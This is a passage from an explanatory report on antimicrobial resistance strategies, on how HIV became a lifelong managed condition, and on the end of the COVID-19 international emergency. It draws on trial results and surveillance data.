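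In Finland, trimethoprim resistance in *E. coli* from urine samples rose from about 10% to 40% between 1978 and 1984, and it continued to rise after the country withdrew the drug. *Regional Dissemination of a Trimethoprim-Resistance Gene Cassette via a Successful Transposable Element* attributes this to a transposon, a piece of DNA that can move between plasmids and the bacterium's chromosome. Once the resistance gene is in the chromosome, the bacterium passes it to all its descendants.

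The table lists some other withdrawals. The figures come from Pennings, except the sulfonamide resistance levels, which come from the review that proposed the 50% rule.

| Drug and place | Change in use | Resistance before | Resistance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sulfonamides, UK | down about 97% | 39% (1991) | 46% (1999) |
| Quinolones, Israel | down 50%, briefly | 12% | 9%, briefly |
| Avoparcin, Danish chickens | ban in 1995 | about 75% | below 5% within a few years |
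| Colistin, Chinese pigs | ban in 2017 | nearly 50% (2015) | below 5% (2018) |
| Piperaquine (malaria), Vietnam | replaced in 2020 | above 80% | near zero in 18 months |

The bans on antibiotic use on farms worked well, although colistin resistance in China had started to fall before the ban, for unknown reasons. The speed at which resistance declined varied a lot, even within one disease. After Malawi stopped using the malaria drug chloroquine in 1993, resistance took about ten years to disappear, compared with eighteen months for piperaquine resistance in Vietnam. Pennings suspects that piperaquine resistance reduces the parasite's fitness more than chloroquine resistance does.

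Pennings set out to collect successes and warns that failures often go unpublished, but her comparison of European countries is less selective. Sixteen countries cut quinolone prescriptions between 2011 and 2021, and resistance in *E. coli* fell in fifteen of them. Resistance rose in the three countries that increased prescriptions.

Hospitals can also reduce resistance by preventing resistant strains from spreading. In US Veterans Affairs hospitals, the share of *Staphylococcus aureus* resistant to methicillin fell from 57.7% to 44.6% between 2007 and 2019, after the hospitals improved surveillance, isolation and hand hygiene. It is hard to say how much of the fall was due to these measures, because the hospitals also prescribed far fewer fluoroquinolones (the main group of quinolones) over roughly the same period.

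### How hard and how long to treat

In 1913 Paul Ehrlich, who developed one of the first effective drugs against syphilis, advised doctors to hit infections hard and early. Two evolutionary arguments support this advice. A high dose kills pathogens quickly, leaving fewer of them to mutate. It also leaves few survivors at the end of treatment, when low drug concentrations favour partly resistant mutants that may later become fully resistant.

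In *The Evolution of Drug Resistance and the Curious Orthodoxy of Aggressive Chemotherapy*, Read, Day and Huijben (2011) accept both arguments but think they address only half the problem. A malaria patient has about a trillion parasites when treatment begins. With a quarter of a billion cases a year, more than 10²⁰ parasites could be exposed to a new drug annually, and at least one of them may well already be resistant. An aggressive dose can't prevent a mutation that has already happened, and it removes the mutant's competitors by killing the susceptible parasites.

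Malaria infections usually contain several strains, probably competing for red blood cells. When a drug kills the sensitive strains, a resistant strain can multiply in their place, an effect called competitive release. Its numbers can double if it made up half of the infection, or grow more than a hundredfold if it made up less than 1%. In one experiment, mice received a million drug-sensitive parasites and ten resistant ones. The resistant parasites stayed extremely rare in untreated mice, but in mice that took the drug pyrimethamine for four days, the sensitive parasites collapsed and the resistant ones took over.

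Gentler treatment can limit the spread of resistance. In *Aggressive Chemotherapy and the Selection of Drug Resistant Pathogens* (2013), Huijben, Bell and colleagues found that treating infected mice less aggressively made resistant parasites more than 150 times less likely to spread to new hosts, without harming the mice's health.

Gentler treatment is not always better. Day and Read (2016), in *Does High-Dose Antimicrobial Chemotherapy Prevent the Evolution of Resistance?*, modelled mutation and competition together and found that the risk of resistance typically rises with the strength of treatment, peaks and then falls. If so, the best dose is either the lowest that cures the patient or the highest that the patient can tolerate. Models with other assumptions give other answers. Kuosmanen, Cairns and colleagues (2021), in *Drug-induced resistance evolution necessitates less aggressive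 treatment*, modelled drugs that themselves increase the mutation rate and found that an intermediate dose gives the best chance of a cure.

The right approach therefore depends on the pathogen. HIV mutates so readily that new resistance within the patient is a major danger, and Read and colleagues think aggressive treatment is probably wise. For tuberculosis, however, they cite an estimate that up to 99% of resistant infections are caught from other people. Preventing new mutations does little to reduce infections acquired this way.

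Researchers have tested the length of treatment much more thoroughly than the dose. *Antibiotic duration for common bacterial infections* (Mo, Tan and Cooper, 2025) found 315 randomized trials that compared shorter and longer courses. Patients did about as well on the shorter course in 85% of the trials, but the review rated only 15% of the trials at low risk of bias.

Few of these trials dealt with severe infections, but the BALANCE trial assigned 3,608 hospital patients with bloodstream infections to either 7 or 14 days of antibiotics. *Antibiotic treatment for 7 versus 14 days in patients with bloodstream infections* reports that 14.5% of the seven-day group died within 90 days, compared with 16.1% of the fourteen-day group. The true difference could plausibly range from 4 percentage points in favour of the shorter course to 0.8 points against it. According to CIDRAP's *Trial supports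 shorter antibiotic treatment for bloodstream infections*, 23% of the seven-day group took antibiotics for longer than planned, but the result held among patients who followed the plan.

The BALANCE trial does not show that shorter courses reduce resistance, because resistant bacteria were uncommon in both groups. *Implications of reducing antibiotic treatment duration for antimicrobial resistance in hospital settings* (Mo, Oonsivilai and colleagues, 2023) found that only five of 206 trials measured whether patients carried resistant gram-negative bacteria, a large group that includes *E. coli*. Together, the five suggest that each extra day of treatment raises the risk of carrying these resistant bacteria by about 7 percentage points, with a plausible range of 3 to 11.

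That estimate is shaky because two of the five trials gave the groups different drugs as well as different durations, and in one trial resistance was more common after the shorter course. The same researchers' simulations also show that a shorter course can increase resistance if the antibiotic kills resistant bacteria in the gut, because stopping early leaves more of them alive. Still, most of the evidence suggests less resistance with shorter courses. *Seven versus fourteen days for resistant bloodstream infections* finds the same tendency in observational studies, though it was never statistically significant.

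Even a short course of antibiotics can have lasting effects. Pennings describes a study in which 60 volunteers took ciprofloxacin for five days. Resistant gut bacteria took over in many cases, and most showed no sign of being replaced by susceptible ones ten weeks later. Avoiding an unnecessary course may therefore do more good than shortening a necessary one by a few days.

For decades, health authorities told patients to finish their antibiotics even if they felt better, partly to prevent resistance. Mo and colleagues note that the World Health Organization, national campaigns and school lessons repeated this advice until recently. For most common bacterial infections, the claim about resistance now looks wrong. Much of the selection for resistance acts on gut bacteria, and every extra day of treatment prolongs it. *Can precision antibiotic prescribing help prevent the spread of carbapenem-resistant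 organisms* calls the fear that short courses breed resistance a misconception.

Read and colleagues wanted researchers to study a more radical rule, that patients stop treatment when they feel better and start again if they get sick. Guidelines have mostly shortened the course instead. The World Health Organization's 2023 handbook recommends about five days for many adults with pneumonia, and three to five for most simple bladder infections in women. Bone infections still need weeks of treatment. Tuberculosis needs months of combination therapy, and the old advice to finish the course still applies to it because interrupting treatment is a known cause of resistance.

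### Rotating drugs between patients

Another idea is to vary which drug a hospital uses. In cycling, doctors on a ward prefer one antibiotic for several weeks and then switch to another. In mixing, they change the drug with each new patient. Either way, a strain resistant to one drug should soon be exposed to another that still kills it. Hospitals have tried cycling since the 1980s, but mostly in small studies that compared a single ward before and after the change.

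van Duijn, Verbrugghe and colleagues (2018), in *The effects of antibiotic cycling and mixing on antibiotic resistance*, ran a much better test in eight intensive care units in five European countries. Each unit spent nine months cycling three groups of antibiotics, switching every six weeks, and nine months mixing them. Chance decided which came first. Once a month, staff took swabs from every patient present and tested them for resistant gram-negative bacteria. They found these bacteria in 23% of patients during cycling and 22% during mixing. Death rates did not differ either.

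The units followed the plan reasonably well. During cycling, use of out-of-turn drugs fell by half to two-thirds, according to CIDRAP's *Antibiotic cycling, mixing don't affect resistance, study says*. But the researchers designed the trial to detect a difference of 10 percentage points, so it could have missed a smaller one. It also compared the two schedules with each other rather than with ordinary prescribing over the same months, so in principle both might have helped equally. Van Duijn and colleagues nevertheless found no reason to recommend either.

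Rotation probably failed in part because all three groups of antibiotics belong to the same chemical family, the beta-lactams, and a single gene can protect bacteria against several of them. Rotation also usually exposes the bacteria in a given patient to only one drug at a time, unlike combination therapy.

Rotating insecticides has not done much better. Researchers in Mexico assigned 24 villages to four ways of using insecticides against mosquitoes, including rotation and applying different chemicals in different places. After three years, none had clearly slowed resistance. *Lessons from oncology* (Huijben, Boampong and colleagues, 2026) calls this the only large field test of its kind for mosquito control.

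Farmers have had more success with refuges, areas of a field that they leave untreated. Susceptible insects from the refuge mate with the few resistant survivors, and many of the offspring are still susceptible. Resistance has appeared much later, or not at all, where farmers used refuges. This evidence comes from comparisons between regions rather than randomized trials, but the differences were large. Bacteria don't mate, so a refuge cannot dilute resistance in the same way. But untreated people carry susceptible strains that compete with resistant ones.

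### Collateral sensitivity

Rotation might work better if resistance to the first drug made bacteria easier to kill with the second, an effect called collateral sensitivity. For example, bacteria can become resistant to antibiotics called aminoglycosides by weakening the voltage across their cell membrane, because that voltage helps the drugs get in. But the pumps that bacteria use to expel some other antibiotics also depend on the voltage, so weakening it makes the bacteria more vulnerable to those drugs. In theory, a doctor could alternate the right two drugs so that resistance to either one made the bacteria more vulnerable to the other.

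Finding the right two drugs is difficult. *Steering and controlling evolution* (Lässig, Mustonen and Nourmohammad, 2023) describes an experiment in which four populations of *E. coli* evolved resistance to tetracycline. When researchers tested them against seven other drugs, the bacteria had become more sensitive to some and more resistant to others, so a poor choice of second drug would make things worse. Bacteria can also reach the same resistance through different mutations, each with its own effects on sensitivity to other drugs, so a pair that works in one patient may fail in another.

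Outside the laboratory, one malaria drug may have unintentionally restored another's effectiveness. In parts of South America, parasites have become sensitive to chloroquine again through a new mutation rather than the return of the original strain. The mutation may also protect them against piperaquine. Pennings considers it unclear whether the parasites changed because people started using piperaquine or because they stopped using chloroquine.

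For antibiotics, collateral sensitivity remains mostly a laboratory finding. The review *Utilizing collateral effects of antibiotic resistance to sustain antibiotic efficacy* discusses barriers to using it in patients.

### Steering and forecasting

Lässig and colleagues treat drug and vaccine policy as a control problem. The controller chooses a goal, acts on an evolving population, and weighs the benefits against the drawbacks, including any resistance the action causes. The immune system controls pathogens by feedback, responding to changes as they appear. People can also use computation to act pre-emptively, but their plans can only be as good as their predictions of the pathogen's evolution.

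Biologists already steer evolution in the laboratory. In one experiment, yeast cells had to use an enzyme from another species to make histidine, a nutrient they need. The researchers reduced the histidine they supplied slowly enough for the cells to keep growing. After about a hundred generations, the yeast could grow without added histidine. This worked because the cells grew better as they approached the researchers' goal. A drug or vaccine instead suppresses the pathogen's growth, so selection favours any variant that escapes.

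In medicine, cancer treatment comes closest to feedback control. In adaptive therapy, doctors adjust treatment as a tumour shrinks or grows, aiming to contain it without the intense selection for resistance that continuous high doses cause. Drug-sensitive cells survive and compete with resistant ones, as in Read and colleagues' proposal for malaria. Pilot studies suggest that this can slow resistance. Hansen, Woods and Read (2017) calculate in *How to Use a Chemotherapeutic Agent* that in some situations containment can more than double the time before treatment fails, even if resistance does not reduce fitness.

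Containment is harder to justify for infections than for cancer, because a patient who still carries the pathogen may infect others, while tumours do not normally spread between people. Each new cancer also starts with few resistant cells, as Huijben, Boampong and colleagues point out, while resistance in bacteria and malaria parasites builds up across the whole population over decades.

Influenza vaccination is pre-emptive because manufacturers need to know which strains to target months before winter. Forecasters estimate how much faster one strain is spreading than the others and project that advantage forward. If the advantage is constant, the ratio of the new strain to the rest grows by the same factor each week. A strain that makes up 2% of infections, and whose ratio to the rest doubles weekly, will reach 25% in four weeks and 84% in eight. If the ratio actually doubles every eight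 days, the strain will reach only 72% by then. Small errors in the estimated advantage matter more in longer forecasts.

A calculation like this can rank only variants that someone has already found. In October 2021 it would have compared versions of Delta, then the dominant variant, and missed Omicron, which came from a separate branch of the virus's family tree. Vaccination can also change the evolution that forecasters are trying to predict. Lässig and colleagues report that it seems to have little effect on how influenza evolves, but may contribute significantly to the evolution of SARS-CoV-2. They add that no general model can yet predict antibiotic resistance well enough to plan treatment around it.

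### How much time can these strategies buy?

The number of drugs that work at any given time is roughly the number introduced each year multiplied by the number of years each one lasts. If a new drug arrives every ten years and lasts twenty, two will be working. Doubling either each drug's useful life or the pace of discovery would raise that to four. *A theoretical examination of the relative importance of evolution management* (McClure and Day, 2014), however, presents a model in which slowing resistance tends to be more effective than speeding up discovery, other things being equal.

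Using a drug sparingly has the best record among strategies for existing antibiotics, but the benefit ranges from a near-complete return of susceptibility within a few years to none. It makes most sense early, before resistance genes have become linked to one another or further mutations have removed the disadvantage that resistance imposes on bacteria. Shorter courses probably help too, and for many infections they are no riskier for patients, so doctors can adopt them without knowing exactly how much resistance they prevent. Cycling did no better than mixing in its best trial. Aggressive treatment is good advice for some pathogens but bad for others, so it should never have become a general rule.

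## How did HIV become a condition managed for life?

In June 1981 the CDC reported that five young gay men in Los Angeles had a rare pneumonia that normally affects people with failing immune systems. French researchers isolated HIV in 1983, and an antibody test went on sale in 1985, before any treatment existed. A person who tested positive could expect to develop AIDS about ten years after infection and die within a year or two of that. If the result became known, they could also lose their job, home or health insurance.

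### HIV exceptionalism

Under established practice for infections such as syphilis, doctors tested patients without asking for special permission and reported the names of those infected to health departments, which traced their sexual partners. For HIV, many US states instead required written consent and counselling before a test, and most did not collect the names of people who tested positive. Ronald Bayer (1991), in *Public Health Policy and the AIDS Epidemic*, called this HIV exceptionalism. He traced it to an alliance of gay organizations, civil libertarians, doctors and health officials, who argued that people who feared exposure would avoid testing. With no treatment to offer, health departments could slow the epidemic only by persuading people to change their behaviour, which required their trust.

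Bayer predicted that the special rules would weaken as medicine improved. By 1991 doctors could prevent the pneumonia with cheap antibiotics, so people who did not know they had HIV were missing out on care. The case for routine testing became much stronger in 1994, when a trial showed that zidovudine during pregnancy and birth cut the share of babies infected from 25.5% to 8.3%. Critics of exceptionalism also argued that special procedures marked HIV as shameful. Its defenders replied that having a drug had not ended discrimination, and that careless disclosure could still expose a woman to violence.

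In 2006 the CDC recommended routine testing for everyone aged 13 to 64 unless they declined, with no separate consent form. The World Health Organization (WHO) and UNAIDS, the UN's programme on AIDS, issued similar guidance a year later for clinics in countries with widespread HIV.

### Why single drugs failed

Zidovudine, the first HIV drug, went on sale in 1987 after a trial in 282 patients with AIDS or severe symptoms. Within about six months, 19 patients on the placebo had died, compared with one on the drug, and the researchers stopped the trial early. In 1989, Brendan Larder and colleagues examined virus from patients who had taken zidovudine for at least six months and found that it had become less sensitive to the drug, in some cases a hundredfold. High-level resistance required several mutations, but the virus kept multiplying in patients on zidovudine alone, so it could gain them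 one after another.

The Concorde trial showed that a single drug could achieve little in the long run. It assigned 1,749 people with HIV but no symptoms in Britain, Ireland and France to take zidovudine immediately or wait until they became ill. Three years later, 92% of the immediate group and 94% of the deferred group were alive.

As new drugs appeared, doctors often added them one at a time for patients whose old drug had stopped working. Each time, only the new drug worked against the virus. Some patients from those years ended up with virus that resisted nearly every available drug.

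### Combination therapy in 1996

In late 1995 and early 1996, US regulators approved the first protease inhibitors, which block a different viral enzyme from the one zidovudine blocks. Doctors could now start three effective drugs together, and a virus rarely gains resistance to all three at once. In one trial, 97 patients who had already taken zidovudine received either the protease inhibitor indinavir, zidovudine with lamivudine, or all three drugs. After 24 weeks, virus in the blood had fallen below 500 copies per millilitre in 90% of those on three drugs, 43% of those on indinavir alone, and none of those on zidovudine with lamivudine.

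US deaths from HIV fell 62%, from 43,115 in 1995 to 16,516 in 1997. Preventive antibiotics had been helping for years, but the timing suggests that the new drug combinations caused this drop. Frank Palella and colleagues followed 1,255 patients with advanced disease and found that deaths fell from 29.4 to 8.8 per 100 patients per year between 1995 and mid-1997, as use of protease inhibitors spread.

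The drugs cost more than $10,000 a year, and most people with HIV lived in countries that could not afford them. Worldwide, AIDS deaths did not peak until 2004, at 2.1 million, according to UNAIDS's *Global HIV statistics* (2026).

### Why treatment is lifelong

Some researchers initially hoped that combination therapy would cure people. In 1997 Alan Perelson, David Ho and colleagues used the speed at which the virus disappeared to estimate that two to three years of complete suppression might clear it from the kinds of cell they had measured. That same year, three research groups found HIV that could still multiply in patients whose blood tests had shown no virus for as long as two years. The virus was in resting memory T cells, immune cells that survive for years so that the body can respond to an infection it has had before.

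In roughly one in a million of these cells, HIV's genes sit in the cell's DNA without producing any virus. HIV drugs mostly work by preventing the infection of new cells, so they do nothing to a cell that already carries the virus. The immune system has no viral proteins to recognize either. Under treatment, this reservoir shrinks by half about every 44 months. A reservoir of a million cells has to halve about 20 times before one cell is left:

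20 × 44 months = 880 months, or about 73 years

The decay is so slow partly because the infected cells sometimes divide, copying the viral genes along with their own.

Researchers next hoped that patients could at least take breaks from treatment. Doctors track HIV's damage by counting CD4 cells, the immune cells it destroys. A healthy adult has roughly 500 to 1,500 per cubic millimetre of blood. The SMART trial assigned 5,472 people to continuous treatment or to treatment that stopped when their count rose above 350 and resumed when it fell below 250. In the group that took breaks, 120 people died or developed an AIDS-related illness, compared with 47 in the group treated continuously. Since then, doctors have advised patients not to stop. Someone who starts treatment at 25 and lives to 75 needs about 18,000 daily doses, so a health service that takes on a new patient commits to supplying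 drugs for decades.

### Institutions for permanent management

UNAIDS began work in 1996, bringing together UN agencies that had been running separate AIDS programmes. It compiles national data, draws up global strategy and targets, and presses governments to commit to them, but it does not run clinics or buy drugs. UNAIDS says its secretariat also helped countries raise their own money for HIV in 2025. Its best-known targets are that 95% of people with HIV should know they have it, 95% of those should be on treatment, and 95% of those should have suppressed virus, meaning no more than 1,000 copies per millilitre. Meeting all three would suppress the virus in 86% of people with HIV. In 2025 the figures were 88%, 89% and 95%, so 74% of people with HIV had suppressed virus.

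The Global Fund, founded in 2002, grants countries money from governments and private donors to fight AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. Committees of officials, community groups and others in each country write the applications. The fund also pools countries' drug orders to lower the price. PEPFAR, the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief, is a US government programme. George W. Bush announced it in 2003 and promised $15 billion over five years. It pays for drugs, laboratories, clinics and staff, mostly through partner organizations. The International AIDS Society credits PEPFAR with saving more than 26 million lives, though any such figure depends on a model of what would have happened without it. Cheaper drugs made programmes on this scale possible. In 2001 the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered a three-drug combination for about $350 a year.

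These institutions made HIV exceptional in a new way. While the special rules on testing were fading, HIV gained its own UN programme, funding and, in many countries, clinics.

National programmes test people, supply pills and measure the virus in patients' blood. Community-led organizations, many of them run by people with HIV, reach those who avoid public clinics and help them stay on treatment. In 12 countries that UNAIDS's *United to end AIDS* (2026) examined, these organizations spent 61% of their money on prevention, testing and care, and foreign donors supplied 99.4% of their funding.

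Programmes also need to know whether the drugs are losing their effect. Resistance surveys check for this by looking for mutations in the virus, often in blood left over from routine tests. A high viral load is not enough evidence, because the patient may have missed doses. *HIV-1 drug resistance among people living with HIV receiving dolutegravir-based anti-retroviral regimens* describes how Uganda did such a survey in 2022 for dolutegravir, now the standard HIV drug. Researchers identified 3,578 leftover samples from people who had taken the drug for at least nine months and still had at least 1,000 copies of the virus per millilitre. They picked 857 at random and could read the relevant viral genes in 511.

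Such surveillance is still limited. By July 2023 only ten countries had completed a survey of resistance in adults taking dolutegravir, according to WHO's *HIV drug resistance* (2024). WHO also asks countries to watch for early warning signs, such as patients collecting pills late or clinics running out, but only 12 of its 45 priority countries reported doing so in 2022.

### Treatment for everyone with HIV

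For years, doctors delayed treatment until a patient's CD4 count had fallen well below normal, because the early drugs had serious side effects and starting them sooner might leave fewer treatment options later. Two large randomized trials, HPTN 052 and START, changed this policy.

HPTN 052 enrolled 1,763 couples in nine countries in which one partner had HIV and the other did not. The infected partners had CD4 counts between 350 and 550. Half of them started treatment at once, and the rest waited until their count fell to 250 or they developed an AIDS-related illness. All the couples received condoms and counselling. By 2011, 39 of the uninfected partners had caught HIV, and genetic comparison traced 28 of these infections to their partners. Only one of the 28 occurred in the early-treatment group, a reduction of 96%. By the end of the trial, there had been 3 such infections in the early-treatment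 group and 43 in the delayed group, and nobody had caught HIV from a partner whose treatment was suppressing the virus. Nearly all the couples were heterosexual, but later studies of gay couples also found no transmission during effective treatment.

START tested whether early treatment benefits the person who takes it. It enrolled 4,685 people in 35 countries with CD4 counts above 500, who started treatment either immediately or when their count fell to 350. Over an average of three years, 42 people in the immediate group died or became seriously ill, compared with 96 in the deferred group, a 57% reduction. The risk was low to begin with, so about 44 people had to start early to prevent one serious illness or death in that time. This result, together with evidence that treatment protects partners, led WHO to recommend in September 2015 that everyone with HIV start treatment, whatever their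 CD4 count.

Treatment has reduced infections in whole populations by much less than 96%. Between 2010 and 2025, the share of people with HIV who were on treatment rose from 24% to 78%, while new infections fell by 42%. In 2025, about a quarter of people with HIV still had unsuppressed virus, many because they didn't know they were infected.

### From the older drugs to dolutegravir

Treating millions of people required a cheap standard combination, and for more than a decade it usually included nevirapine or efavirenz, two drugs from a class called NNRTIs. A single mutation can make the virus resistant to either one. Rich countries tested each patient's virus for resistance before choosing drugs, but most African programmes could not afford to. Resistant virus then spread to people who had never taken the drugs. Be in the KNOW's *Act now to tackle HIV drug resistance, WHO urges* reports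 that across ten African countries, 45% of infants with HIV had NNRTI-resistant virus before any treatment.

WHO began recommending dolutegravir as the preferred first treatment in 2018. It initially advised caution for women who might become pregnant, because early data from Botswana suggested a risk of birth defects, but dropped this restriction in 2019 after further data weakened the concern. Dolutegravir blocks integrase, the enzyme that inserts HIV's genes into a cell's DNA. It binds tightly, and the mutations that weaken this binding tend to slow the virus's replication, so resistance evolves less readily. Manufacturers had agreed in 2017 to sell a daily pill combining dolutegravir with tenofovir and lamivudine for about $75 a year. By July 2023, 91% of the countries reporting to WHO had adopted dolutegravir as their preferred first treatment for adults.

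*Patterns of HIV-1 viral load suppression and drug resistance* reports that in the Rakai region of Uganda, the share of people with HIV whose virus was suppressed rose from 57% in 2014 to 90% in 2022. Some of that rise came from treating more people, but drug resistance also became less common. Among people who had taken HIV drugs and still had detectable virus, the share with any resistance fell from 51% to 28%. *High HIV viral suppression among adults receiving WHO-recommended first-line dolutegravir-based antiretroviral therapy* pooled 22 studies from 13 countries and found that the virus was suppressed in 98% of patients after two years, not counting those who had stopped treatment.

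### Resistance to dolutegravir

WHO warns in its latest fact sheet, *HIV drug resistance* (2025), that resistance to dolutegravir may be more common than expected. In clinical trials, fewer than 3% of people whose treatment failed had this resistance, but most surveys of ordinary care have found higher rates. The table includes only people who had detectable virus while taking dolutegravir.

| Place and period | People with test results | Resistant to dolutegravir |
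|---|---|---|
| Eight cohorts, mostly in rich countries, 2013–2021 | 599 | 4.8% |
| Malawi, 2020–2021 | 213 | 8.6% |
| Ukraine, 2020–2021 | 366 | 6.6% |
| Gaza province, Mozambique, 2021–2022 | 183 | 19.6% |
| Uganda (adults), 2022 | 255 | 3.9% |
| Lesotho, up to April 2026 | 298 | 8.1% |

The resistance figures depend heavily on whom the researchers tested. Bhatt (2025) describes the Mozambican study, which began with 717 people who had switched from older drugs and had high viral loads. After three counselling sessions about taking the pills, 500 of them had the virus under control again. The researchers looked for resistance only in the rest, whose high viral loads were less likely to be due to missed doses. They found resistant virus in 36 people, which was 19.6% of those tested but only 5% of the original 717. *HIV Dolutegravir resistance and multiclass failure in Mozambique* reports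 a higher rate, 13 out of 28, but with so few people the true rate could be anywhere from about a quarter to two-thirds.

The Lesotho study allows a rough estimate of how common resistance is among everyone taking dolutegravir. Of 26,919 people on the drug, 745 repeatedly had detectable virus. If 8.1% of all 745 had resistant virus, that would be about 60 people, or one in 450 of those treated. This assumes that the people without test results resembled those with them, and it misses anyone who had dropped out of care. Anna Klicpera and colleagues, who ran the study, note in *Abstract Supplement HIV Glasgow* (2026) that published reports often lack clear denominators.

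Resistance seems most likely when dolutegravir is almost the only effective drug a patient is taking. In the eight cohorts, the odds of resistance were 34 times as high in people taking only dolutegravir as in people taking three drugs. Many African patients switched to the new pill without a resistance test, and some already had virus that resisted the other two drugs in it. In Lesotho, 60% of people with dolutegravir resistance also had virus resistant to tenofovir or the drug they took in its place, compared with 4% of the others, according to aidsmap's *Dolutegravir resistance has not risen in Lesotho cohort* (November 2026). aidsmap notes that this does not prove that resistance to the other drugs came first.

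The evidence conflicts on whether resistance is rising. In South Africa, it rose from 2.7% in 2021 to 11.1% in 2022 among people who had unsuppressed virus despite having dolutegravir in their blood. A South African model projects that resistance among people whose treatment is failing will grow from 18% in 2023 to 42% by 2035 unless the country acts. In Lesotho, the rate had not risen in three years. The percentage with resistance can also rise when the number of resistant cases stays the same, because better counselling leaves fewer people with unsuppressed virus.

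Dolutegravir still works for the great majority of patients, and most of those with detectable virus need help taking their pills rather than a different drug. But resistance to the older drugs became a crisis when it spread to people who had never taken them, and very few surveys have checked for such spread since dolutegravir came into wide use. In Haiti, a survey of 83 infants whose mothers took dolutegravir found one with resistant virus. The infant may have caught the resistant virus from its mother, or the virus may have become resistant in the infant through exposure to traces of the drug in breast milk.

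### Lenacapavir

People without HIV can also take drugs to avoid catching it, a practice called pre-exposure prophylaxis, or PrEP. Daily pills work well for those who take them consistently. Lenacapavir, which disrupts the protein shell around the virus's genes, needs only one injection every six months.

The PURPOSE 1 trial enrolled 5,338 young women in South Africa and Uganda. None of the 2,134 who received lenacapavir caught HIV. Among those assigned to daily pills, 16 of 1,068 caught HIV on one combination and 39 of 2,136 on a newer one. Blood tests showed that most of these women took few of their pills, so much of lenacapavir's advantage probably came from not having to remember a daily dose. PURPOSE 2 enrolled mainly gay and bisexual men and transgender people. Two of the 2,179 who received lenacapavir caught HIV, compared with 9 of the 1,086 assigned to pills.

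Both people infected in PURPOSE 2 despite lenacapavir had virus with a mutation that causes resistance to the drug. Lenacapavir acts alone, so any virus that causes an infection despite it faces strong selection for resistance. The drug also stays in the body at falling levels for months after the last injection, which could select for resistant virus in someone infected during that time. But WHO says most known lenacapavir resistance mutations slow the virus's replication, and it does not expect them to weaken the drugs it recommends for treatment. Cabotegravir, a PrEP injection given every two months, poses a greater risk to treatment because it belongs to the same class as dolutegravir. People who catch HIV while using cabotegravir may carry virus that resists both drugs.

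By October 2026, 175,000 people in nine African countries had received lenacapavir, an injection that prevents HIV, according to UNAIDS's *Ending AIDS starts with access* (2026). Generic versions should cost $40 a year in eligible poorer countries from 2027. Researchers in the PURPOSE 1 trial estimated that about 2.4% of women like the participants would catch HIV each year without preventive drugs (PrEP). If all 175,000 people faced that risk and stayed on lenacapavir, it would prevent about 4,200 infections a year, at a drug cost of roughly $1,700 per infection prevented. Among people with a 0.2% annual risk, preventing one infection would cost $20,000. Lenacapavir could therefore prevent many infections cheaply, but only if programmes find the people most at risk.

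### HIV as an ordinary chronic disease

Treating HIV like other chronic diseases has brought benefits. Routine testing finds people who would never have asked for a test, and most patients take one pill a day and live for decades. As they age, they also need care for high blood pressure and diabetes, which an ordinary clinic can provide at the same visit as HIV treatment. Critics had long complained that separate HIV programmes drew staff and money away from the rest of the health service. WHO's *Integration, innovation and community leadership key to ending HIV, hepatitis and STIs* (2026) now lists combining services as a priority.

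Ordinary clinics, however, often treat people with HIV badly. In surveys from 25 countries, UNAIDS found that 13% of people with HIV had experienced stigma or discrimination in the past year when seeking HIV care, and 25% had when seeking other health care, including 12% whom providers turned away. Exceptionalism was partly a response to such treatment, and people with HIV still needed confidentiality after the drugs improved. Across 34 countries, 39% of adults still hold discriminatory attitudes, such as being unwilling to buy vegetables from a shopkeeper with HIV.

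A manageable disease is also easier to neglect. Over the past decade, between 25% and 40% of people with HIV already had advanced disease when they were diagnosed or started treatment, with no lasting improvement. Prevention received only 11% of HIV funding in poorer countries in 2024. Once HIV has to compete with every other disease for money, donors also find it easier to withdraw support, as several did in 2025.

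### Treatment coverage in 2026

UNAIDS reported in November 2026 that 32.1 million people were receiving HIV treatment. That is 78% of the 41.0 million people living with HIV in 2025, according to UNAIDS's central estimate. Global Issues' *Decades of gains against AIDS could unravel as HIV funding dries up* (2026) gives the same treatment figure but puts the total with HIV at 40 million.

| Millions of people | 2010 | 2015 | 2020 | 2025 |
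|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living with HIV | 32.5 | 35.9 | 38.9 | 41.0 |
| On treatment | 7.6 | 16.8 | 26.3 | 32.1 |
| New infections in the year | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| AIDS-related deaths in the year | 1.3 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

The number of people who need treatment is still growing. About a million more people were on treatment at the end of 2025 than a year earlier. At that pace, about 37 million people would be on treatment by 2030, fewer than the number who have HIV today.

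Of the 8.9 million people with HIV who are not on treatment, about 5 million don't know they have it, so nearly 4 million know but are not taking the drugs. Treatment reaches 84% of women with HIV, 74% of men and only 55% of children. Children make up 3% of people with HIV but about 11% of those who die of AIDS.

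## How did COVID-19 pass from emergency to routine management?

By 2023, most people in the world had some immunity to COVID-19 from infection, vaccination or both, and an infected person was far less likely to die than in 2020. No single treatment had made the disease manageable the way an effective drug combination had for HIV. Governments now had to decide which parts of the emergency response to keep.

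### The end of the international emergency

WHO declared a public health emergency of international concern on 30 January 2020, when countries outside China had reported fewer than 100 cases and no deaths. This was then the highest level of alarm under the International Health Regulations, the agreement that governs how countries report and respond to diseases that may cross borders. An emergency committee of outside experts reviewed the declaration every few months. At its 15th meeting, on 4 May 2023, the committee advised ending the emergency, and WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, ended it the next day.

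The committee's chair, Didier Houssin, gave three reasons for ending the emergency, according to the press conference transcript from WHO (2023). First, deaths had fallen and immunity had risen. Second, an emergency declaration is meant to mobilize countries quickly and does not suit a chronic problem. Third, the committee believed that WHO could end the emergency without leading countries to think the danger had passed. Two or three members hesitated before agreeing. COVID-19 was still causing one reported death every three minutes, or about 3,400 a week.

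WHO also needed a legal instrument for the years after the emergency. The temporary recommendations it issues in emergencies lapse after three months unless it renews them. The Regulations also allow standing recommendations on continuing risks, but WHO had issued none until 9 August 2023, when Tedros issued a set for COVID-19. WHO issued another for mpox twelve days later.

WHO's *Extension of the standing recommendations for COVID-19* (2025) asks countries to keep monitoring the virus, share genetic sequences, and report hospitalizations and deaths. It also asks them to offer vaccines to people at high risk, treat patients within ordinary health services, and lift any remaining travel restrictions. WHO cannot force countries to comply. It renewed the recommendations in April 2025 and again a year later (*Extension of the standing recommendations for COVID-19*, 2026).

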